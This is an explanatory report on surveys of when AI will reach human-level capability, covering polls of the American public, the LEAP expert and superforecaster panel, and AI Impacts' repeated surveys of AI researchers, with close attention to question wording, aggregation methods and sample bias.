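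To say whether AI is moving too fast, people have to compare how fast they think it is moving with how fast they would like it to move. A change in either can raise the share who answer "too fast". Someone who expects human-level AI in 2035 and then loses work to a chatbot may switch from "about right" to "too fast" while still expecting it in 2035. Someone else might bring their date forward from 2050 to 2030, welcome the earlier date, and keep answering "about right".

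Two people quoted by the Los Angeles Times react differently to AI but could well have the same expectations about the technology. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries most about jobs, including his own, and pictures self-driving trucks running day and night. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, expects AI to keep progressing fast but says the speed "doesn't really bother me". Neither gives a date.

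In the Economist/YouGov poll, the groups that rated AI's reasoning more highly were also more comfortable with its pace, which suggests that answering "too fast" is not mainly a sign of believing that powerful AI is close. Among adults under 45, 48% said that AI reasons as well as humans or better and 28% called the pace about right, compared with 31% and 18% of older adults. Republicans likewise rated AI's reasoning higher than Democrats did and were less likely to say that it was advancing too quickly (66% to 71%). The party gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast". The age pattern is less reliable, because AP-NORC found more concern about speed among people under 30 than among those 60 and over.

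Disapproval and belief have also moved in different directions. The table compares answers to YouGov's intelligence question with answers to other questions, mostly from the same surveys.

| Share of Americans | April 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is, or is likely to become, more intelligent than people | 63% | 58% | 60% | 54% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 39% | 37% | 45% |
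| AI's effects on society will be negative | – | 42% | 40% | 46% |
| AI should be much more regulated | – | 41% | 41% | 48% |

Between 2025 and 2026, YouGov's three measures of worry and disapproval rose by six to eight points, while belief that AI will surpass people fell by six. YouGov didn't ask about pace in these surveys, but the share saying AI is moving "too fast" would very likely have risen too. Using that increase as evidence that people expected advanced AI sooner would have given the wrong direction of change.

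An earlier jump in concern was larger. Pew Research Center (2025) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in summer 2023 and was 51% in August 2024. Over roughly the period of that jump, the share of AIMS respondents who thought AI could be sentient someday rose only from 35% to 38%.

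An apparent rise in disapproval can also come from a change in question wording. YouGov (2024) compared the 42% who expected AI's effects on society to be negative in March 2024 with 35% in June 2023. But in June 2023 it had asked people to describe the effects of several technologies, including AI, while in March 2024 it asked what the effects of AI "will be". The 2024 survey also included the older question, and 36% answered it negatively, practically unchanged from 2023.

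## Panels that put the same questions to the same people

Unlike the polls described so far, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, questions the same people each time. It began in June 2025, and in spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040. Over those nine months, experts and superforecasters came to expect a larger impact, while the public's expectations barely changed. It is harder to tell whether expected arrival dates changed, because the panel has AGI dates only from the spring 2026 wave.

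### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel after its first three waves, when 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted the kind of expert a policymaker might call, so it invited highly cited authors, staff of leading AI companies and people on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. It also recruited 60 superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them.

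The public group had about 1,400 members. Most had taken part in the institute's earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The institute picked those who had been highly engaged in projects lasting several weeks. It then invited more people without college degrees and more Republicans over 50, because it had too few of them. It also weighted the group to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party.

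LEAP sends out a survey about once a month, with five or six questions, background data and a box for written reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Pew aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its main panel. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8, and the institute offers prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. Most months bring new questions, and the institute plans to repeat the recurring ones only once a year, so LEAP measures changes of mind much less often than it collects forecasts.

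Of the about 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. Those who did were twice as likely as the invitees to have ties to effective altruism (28% compared with 14%), a movement whose members often worry about risks from advanced AI. They were less than half as likely to work at a top AI lab (8% compared with 18%). Weighting brings both figures close to their targets and gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting hardly changed the results, which is somewhat reassuring. But experts willing to spend nine hours a year on AI forecasts may differ in unrecorded ways from those who ignored the invitation.

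For most questions the institute publishes each group's median. When respondents divide 100% among several options, it uses the average instead, because the medians of separate options may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people answer 60-30-10, 10-60-30 and 30-10-60, the median for each of the three options is 30%, and the medians add up to only 90%.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

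The first wave included the three progress scenarios that Karger and colleagues also used in their economic study. Each is several paragraphs long and covers far more than software jobs and taxis.

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student's, and people still make the breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve existing technology | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
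| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints as part of a human team | AI could replace nearly the whole team | No human does the job better |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home, as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing too |
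| Average expert's answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. AI counts as having an ability if it performs about as reliably as a professional in 2025 and the computing costs no more than that professional's pay for the same time.

Experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers for the rapid scenario ranged from 10% to 30%, and one expert called the scenario "unhinged". Some disagreed because they read the same history differently. One expert thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years, while another thought progress over the last three years had been immense and expected highly autonomous systems.

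The scenarios also don't cover the years after 2030, so someone who expects slow progress until then may believe that human-level AI will arrive in 2033 or in 2090.

### Votes published as probabilities

The percentages in the table's last row are predicted vote shares, which the institute first published as probabilities. In November 2025 it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030.

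After the forum post that raised the problem, a second critic worked through how people might have answered. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a probability $p$. They think that 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't. The share they should expect is then

$$s = 0.85\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)$$

| Believed chance of rapid progress | Expected share choosing "rapid" |
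|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 17% | 23% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 80% | 70% |

With these invented numbers, a respondent who predicted a share of 23% would believe the probability was 17%. The gap is modest here, but its size depends on how much the respondent trusts the panel to recognize rapid progress, and the institute didn't ask about that.

It also depends on how people arrived at their number. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the outcomes they consider possible, as in the formula. Someone who gave the most likely outcome instead would have answered 10% in the first two rows of the table and 85% in the last. Someone who misread the question would have written down $p$. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had made this mistake. Others probably did too, since the question came before three long scenarios, and the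 institute had to discard a different question about AI in schools that people had understood in opposite ways.

The question described the panel to respondents as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the actual shares were 22% and 24%. This probably mattered little, because Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the fields' forecasts.

The institute corrected the wording but defended the question. It argued that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote provides a result it can use to score forecasts and award prizes. Its researchers also argued that an expert panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than any single member's. If one panelist would call progress rapid no matter what happens, it is useful to have that panelist predict what the others will say. The researchers added that this was one of 18 questions in the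 first three waves, and that their main findings rested on several others.

Scoring is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the simpler question of how likely each scenario is. The same survey included a question about AI's impact by 2040 that the institute said it would never score because the answer was too subjective, so it was evidently willing to ask for an opinion. Asking both questions would have shown what experts believed and how much they expected the panel to agree with them.

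However people read the question, an average of 23% suggests that most experts thought rapid progress by 2030 was less likely than not. The average isn't precise enough to show, for example, whether they thought the chance was one in four or one in six.

### Scenarios as conditions

In their economic study, Karger and colleagues directly asked economists, AI industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public how likely each scenario was. Participants then forecast what would happen to measures such as economic growth, productivity and the share of people in the labor force if each scenario came true.

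Splitting the forecast like this helps because people can agree about the economy while disagreeing about AI. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2% a year to 3%. Another gives it a 10% chance but thinks it would raise growth to 7%. Both forecast average growth of 2.5%, although the first thinks rapid progress is five times as likely. Their growth forecasts alone wouldn't reveal this difference, so ordinary economic forecasts are poor evidence of when people expect advanced AI. But the study was a single survey, so it can't show whether anyone's view of the scenarios changed.

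LEAP has since used its scenarios in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe was defined as killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The tenth wave, in June and July, covered possible benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

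Neither report gives a new arrival date for AGI, and the conditional forecasts don't imply one. A respondent who is told to assume rapid progress can give the same answer whether they think such progress is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If these forecasts rise in a later wave, it will mean that people expect AI to have larger effects, not that they expect it to arrive sooner.

### Impact by 2040, asked twice

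The question that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, used the Technological Richter Scale. The writer Nate Silver devised this ten-level scale to rank technologies by their effect on society, much as the original Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Each step up stands for a much larger effect. LEAP used the top six levels:

- Level 5, technology of the month, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers
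- Level 6, technology of the year, such as the VCR
- Level 7, technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media
- Level 8, technology of the century, such as electricity or cars
- Level 9, technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the wheel
- Level 10, an event that alters the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans

Panelists divided 100% among the levels according to how likely they thought AI was to be at each one by the end of 2040. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities. For someone who gives levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each, it is 7.5.

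The institute compared only people who took part both times, including the 264 experts and superforecasters, so new members with different views can't have moved the averages.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert could raise their expected level by 0.20 by moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for instance from credit cards to electricity. The superforecasters' change was about twice as large and closed roughly half of their gap with the experts, while the public fell further behind both groups.

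Much of the experts' change seems to have come from giving less probability to low-impact futures. The combined chance that experts as a whole gave levels 9 and 10 rose from 32% in the first wave to 35% in the eighth. These figures include people who took part only once, but such a small rise can't account for much of the 0.20. The share of matched experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which fits the same explanation. Among superforecasters, the level most often chosen as most likely moved from 7 to 8.

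The deadline was the end of 2040 both times, so the answers don't drift as "years from now" answers do. The rise may still mean that panelists expect the same AI to arrive earlier, leaving it more time to change society before 2040. Or they may expect it on the same date but think it will matter more, perhaps because they have watched their own workplaces adopt it. The institute's headline described experts as updating their timelines, but a question about impact can't show whether they did.

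### How many people changed their minds

Between the two waves, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If these shares describe the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, about 40 people rose by more than a level and about 29 fell by that much. A repeated cross-section would have shown only the modest net rise. The panel also shows that about a quarter of participants changed their answers by several times the average shift, and that nearly half of those changes were downward.

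Some of them may not have changed their minds. Dividing 100% among six levels is hard, and few people will remember what they entered nine months earlier. Someone whose views are stable might put most of the probability on level 7 one day and on level 8 or 9 another. The institute could estimate how much of the movement is noise by asking some panelists the same question again after two weeks, when little about AI would have changed.

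The large moves alone also don't prove that opinion shifted upward. If 69 people were each equally likely to move up or down, a gap of 11 between the two directions could easily arise by chance, since its margin of error is about 16. The rise in the averages is better evidence because it includes everyone's smaller adjustments and appears in both groups and in their favorite answers.

### AGI by 2050, eight-hour software tasks by 2030

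In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. This question is also about the panel's future opinion, but it avoids the confusion over the scenarios because respondents give the probability of a majority.

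The 2050 date that headlines give for experts' AGI forecasts assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the experts see a 20% chance that it won't. Including that possibility, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different experts.

The later AGI answers are also hard to reconcile with the scenario answers. The rapid scenario for 2030 is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI, since it requires AI that competes with the best human minds and robots that can do household plumbing. Yet experts gave it 23% on average, higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the later answers. Their answers about impact suggest that they didn't become more skeptical in between. Part of the explanation may be that a few high answers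 pull up an average but not a median, and that "best matching" allows the world to fall short of the full scenario. The rest may be the confusion between votes and probabilities. Either way, the 23% probably overstates how likely experts thought such capable AI was by 2030.

The institute's summary of the wave gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters, but it compares both groups with the public on a narrower milestone. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Panelists forecast when an AI would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

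The three groups nearly agreed about the near future. When the survey opened, the best AI could do tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The public therefore expected the length to double in eight months and then take about another ten years to grow from three hours to eight, or roughly one doubling every seven years. It seems more likely that people answered the two questions separately than that they expected such an abrupt slowdown. They could base their first answer on the recent figures in front of them, but for the second they had to decide how far away a full day's work felt.

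The near-term forecasts were soon out of date. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasts from the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, had also gone out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that wave closed.

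Surprises like these may explain why experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact. A panel can test this better than a poll can, because the institute knows whose forecasts were too low. If those people later raised their other forecasts more than panelists who had been about right, the surprises probably played a part. If everyone raised their forecasts equally, the cause is more likely something they all experienced, such as the general tone of the news.

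In the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, and they still expect a slightly smaller impact by 2040. But on both capability milestones in the eighth wave, they gave earlier dates than the experts did. They may have changed their forecasts more than the experts did because people who do well in forecasting tournaments are used to revising their numbers when new results come in.

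### Why the panel's public expects less

In LEAP's first three waves, the public expected less progress than experts on most questions, and the gap on eight-hour tasks is in the same direction. The public also expected less harm in the ninth wave, giving a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. These members of the public seem to expect less impact from AI overall, rather than simply having a gloomier view of it.

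The 2023 AIMS supplement gives almost the opposite impression, with a median estimate of two years until AGI. But AIMS respondents were asked for a quick guess and given no definition of AGI, whereas LEAP respondents read background data and precise criteria before they answer. Someone can think a good chatbot already counts as AGI and also that an AI able to do a full day's programming is more than ten years away.

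Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's low forecasts. The institute removed 35 public participants (about 2.5% of the group) who rushed and wrote almost nothing. Murphy and colleagues also found only weak relationships between people's forecasting records in earlier studies and their answers. Those with better records didn't consistently expect more or less progress.

### Dropout and practice

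The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, equal to 82%, 97% and 73% of those in each group who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues report a steeper early loss among experts, who completed 23% fewer surveys in the second wave than in the first. The 82% figure implies a pool of at most 339 experts, and a 23% fall from that would leave no more than 261, so the 277 presumably include some who answered only part of the survey.

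By the eighth wave, 264 experts and superforecasters had answers that could be compared with their own earlier ones, about two-thirds of those who had completed one of the first three surveys. This comparison measures how views changed among the people who stayed, but not among those who left. If a third of the experts left and their views didn't change, the average rise among all the original experts would be about 0.13 instead of 0.20. The true figure could also be higher if people at AI companies were the most likely to be too busy to continue and the most impressed by what they saw at work.

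Practice is a bigger concern for the public than for experts, who already think about AI for a living. At the pace of the first three waves, someone who answered all eight surveys would have spent almost four hours reading about AI and writing down reasons for their forecasts, which few Americans have done. These participants were also unusually diligent to begin with, and the weighting doesn't correct for that.

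Yet the public's average on the impact scale rose by only 0.07. If months of practice were making ordinary people more like experts, their answers should have moved toward the experts' answers, but the gap widened. Practice may have had little effect on this question, or it may have hidden a fall that would otherwise have occurred. The institute could find out by asking new people the same question at the same time as the panel. If their answers matched the panel's, the panel's small change would be a reasonable guide to how views changed among similar people outside it.

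## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Researchers were asking AI specialists for dates long before LEAP began in 2025. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey of four groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would exist by 2040. The date was that early largely because people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the answers. Their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom thought the questionnaire might be worth repeating. The survey series that began in 2016 used a harder milestone and different respondents, so its later dates don't show that specialists had become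 more skeptical.

### Four waves in eight years

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2022 it invited only a random half of them, because the address list was shared with another survey. That year, 738 people (17%) responded between 12 June and 3 August, about four months before ChatGPT came out.

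For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts added four more venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and wrote to every author it could find. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered 1,003 researchers $50 to take part and another 1,003 no payment. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). The survey ran in October 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for almost 11 months and GPT-4 for seven.

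AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in December 2024 but did not publish the results until 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) responded. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

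The newest dates in the series are therefore two years old and don't reflect what researchers learned from AI's progress in 2025 and 2026. Many readers will still see the older dates. For example, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) quotes the 2023 result.

The series skips 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a survey from that year, but the survey used an easier definition of HLMI and many reworded questions, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of its data as not comparable.

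### From three answers to one date

To see how averaging people's curves produces a group's date, suppose that three researchers answer the version that fixes the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%:

- Ana says 3, 10 and 23 years.
- Ben says 6, 20 and 46 years.
- Carl says 32, 100 and 232 years.

A gamma curve fits each set of answers closely, and it supplies a probability for every other year too.

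| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 1% | 24% |
| 15 | 72% | 36% | 3% | 37% |
| 25 | 92% | 62% | 7% | 54% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 21% | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The average probability passes 50% after about 22 years, so in a 2023 survey the group's date would be 2045. The three 50% answers have a median of 20 years and a mean of 43 years.

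Averaging probabilities instead of years keeps one extreme answer from dominating the result. If Carl doubled all his numbers, the group's date would be only a year later. If he said "never", it would be about two years later. Some researchers do answer "never". In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered those answers as 100 million years.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested how much the choices in this method matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three points from a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the answers had poor fits like this, but the group's forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that match all three points.

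Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean made a bigger difference. It gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, because the mean includes the small groups at both extremes. Adamczewski isn't sure which is better.

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The first three columns of dates come from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
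|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | – |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | – |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 | – |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 | – |

The one-year change in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2022 is too small to mean anything, because small changes to code and data cleaning also moved the 2022 date by a year. AI Impacts first published that date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later got 2060 from the same answers. On this question, researchers as a group gave roughly the same calendar year in both surveys, so the time remaining fell from 45 years to about 37.

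The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. Grace and colleagues checked this change on the half of the sample that had answered with a number of years. They compared trimmed means, averages taken after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends. The time until a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). If the test used the raw answers, about one of those years is just the time that had passed between the surveys. The remaining change is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

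In the next wave, 14 months later, the date was another five years earlier. Portfolio gives no margin of error for this change, but the spread of the earlier answers suggests one of roughly four years. The date therefore probably did move, but by an uncertain amount.

The date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The 2016 and 2022 figures rest on only 97 and 202 answers, so part of these shifts may be noise. The confidence interval for the 48-year shift runs from 13 to 62 years.

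A 48-year fall also sounds like a much bigger change of opinion than a 13-year one, but it may not be. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the average HLMI curve takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50%, and the FAOL curve takes 59. On a flatter curve, the same change in probability moves the date further, in this case nearly four times as far. Since 48 is also nearly four times 13, researchers may have raised their probabilities for the two milestones by similar amounts. (The two dates are decades apart in every wave, probably in large part because of how the questions are worded.)

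The 10% dates changed less, and in 2023 both were slightly later than in 2016. Someone who compared only those two waves could report that researchers' HLMI forecast had moved 14 years earlier or two years later, depending on which row of the table they used.

### Novels, surgeons and theorems

Researchers also predicted when narrower tasks would become feasible for AI, and these predictions are easier to check against events. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and each respondent saw four of them, so each predicted date is based on about 250 answers.

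Thirty-two of the tasks were the same as in 2022. The date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. That is much less than the 13 years for HLMI, but most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with. Counting the year that passed between surveys, a task that was ten years away in 2022 and moved one year earlier had its remaining time shrink by about a fifth, compared with about a third for HLMI.

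The table shows how much sooner respondents in 2023 expected some of the tasks and occupations, using the same test as for HLMI. Negative numbers mean respondents expected them later.

| Milestone | Years sooner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automating the job of AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Writing a novel or story that could be a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
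| Fully automating the job of surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Fully automating the job of retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Fully automating the job of truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

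Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed by a statistically significant amount, all toward earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two such changes, in either direction. Several of the seven tasks involve language, including writing a bestseller, transcribing speech and giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer. ChatGPT had made progress in language easy to see. The forecast for truck driving, which had little to do with ChatGPT, didn't change.

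Over the longer period, however, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later, as had those for three of the four occupations (AI researcher was the exception). It is strange that forecasts moved earlier for a machine that can do everything but later for most of the individual skills. One possible reason is that many of the tasks had seemed only a few years away in 2016. When those years passed, researchers who thought AI still couldn't do them had to give later dates, but nobody had to revise a date in the 2060s because it hadn't passed yet.

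The 2023 respondents were far too cautious about mathematics. As a group, they gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving publishable theorems by 2045, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, and in November of that year the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI's help. The survey's wording requires AI to work without further human input, so it is debatable whether a particular proof qualifies, but 2050 still looks much too late.

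About half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so one early arrival doesn't show that a group's forecasts are biased. But this one came after about three years instead of the expected 27, and it fits a wider pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the general public, but they too underestimated progress.

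### Did researchers change their minds?

The survey draws a new sample each time, so the 13-year change could in principle come from asking different people, although some have taken part more than once.

The four venues added in 2023 could explain only a small part of the 48-year shift in the FAOL date. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of that year's sample. Their HLMI date differed from everyone else's by only about three months, and their FAOL date by about six years. Adding the other 42% could therefore have shifted the FAOL date by roughly two and a half years.

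The mix of countries matters more. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. But even a 20-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample between the waves, which would be a huge change in so short a time, would have moved the overall forecast only about two years earlier.

The question format does not explain the change either. In 2023, half the sample gave probabilities for fixed years, a format that produces later dates. Their answers put HLMI 34 years away, still sooner than the 37 years from both halves of the 2022 sample combined.

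The best explanation is therefore that publishing AI researchers really did change their minds. The change doesn't seem to have come from a new sense that their own fields were speeding up. AI Impacts asks respondents whether progress in their area was faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share answering "second half" was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Researchers may have been reacting more to what the best systems could do than to progress in their own specialty.

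The comparison with 2024 is a little weaker. AI Impacts removed nearly a quarter of the 2024 responses because it had invited those people by mistake, and Grace and colleagues don't list any such step among their exclusions for 2023. The response rate was also a third lower in 2024. These differences may not have affected the date, but they could more easily account for a five-year change than a 13-year one.

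### A date that few researchers share

Researchers disagree more than a single date like 2047 suggests. Adamczewski examined the raw 2023 answers about HLMI. Among people who said how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20, but 15% said seven or fewer and 15% said 50 or more. Among those who estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%. Many researchers in 2023 were therefore more skeptical than the typical researcher had been in 2022, even though the group's date had moved earlier by more than a decade.

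AI researchers may not realize how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

Researchers' opinions on FAOL fall roughly into two camps. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who thought it almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. The average can therefore be 50% even if few researchers put the chance near 50%. The aggregate date depends mostly on the relative size of the camps, so it could move by decades if a modest share of researchers switched camps and no one else changed their mind.

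This disagreement is easy to miss in the published charts, which show a narrow band around the average curve. The band is a confidence interval for the average, and it got narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger. Adamczewski recommends shading the middle half of the individual curves instead. He also suggests giving two dates rather than one. When he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and used medians, he got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

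### The critics and the replies

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered its critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Most of the criticism concerned the survey's questions about human extinction, but some of it applies equally to the forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

Critics have complained that the 15% response rate is low. AI Impacts replies that it is normal or even high for this kind of survey. The median rate in one analysis of 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. This is a fair defense of the effort that went into the survey, but it doesn't show that the 85% who didn't respond would have given the same dates.

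To see how respondents differed from nonrespondents, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most such traits had no significant association with the dates people gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The exception was an Asian education, which was associated with earlier dates. Since people in Asia responded slightly less often than others, a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

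People who think a lot about advanced AI may also be more likely to respond, and data on respondents' jobs and citations wouldn't reveal this bias. AI Impacts tries to limit it by telling invitees only that the survey is about "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so such people can't have made up much of the sample.

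Self-selection bias could have produced the 13-year change only if it had grown sharply between 2022 and 2023, but the response rate hardly changed between those years. The response rate fell in 2024, so self-selection could have had a larger effect on the latest date.

Some critics suspected that people had quit partway through because the questions annoyed them. AI Impacts points out that 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey. Of those who saw the most frequently skipped question, about when AI could replace AI researchers, 90% answered it. This reply is convincing for 2023 but doesn't cover the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished. If the people who dropped out in 2022 had unusual views about timing, the starting point for the 13-year change is slightly off, but their views would have to be very skewed to account for most of the change.

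Selection also happens before invitations go out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, presumably because pessimists are less likely to make a career in it. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, since the missing pessimists never became AI researchers. The 2024 wave may have the opposite problem. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey will increasingly give later dates than the field as a whole would.

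Another objection is that AI researchers have no sound basis for these predictions. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that experts' predictions are often inconsistent, but argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, and that those of thousands of informed people are better than most. Poor accuracy is a good reason not to plan around 2042, but it matters less for studying what researchers expect, since a survey can still measure expectations that turn out to be wrong.

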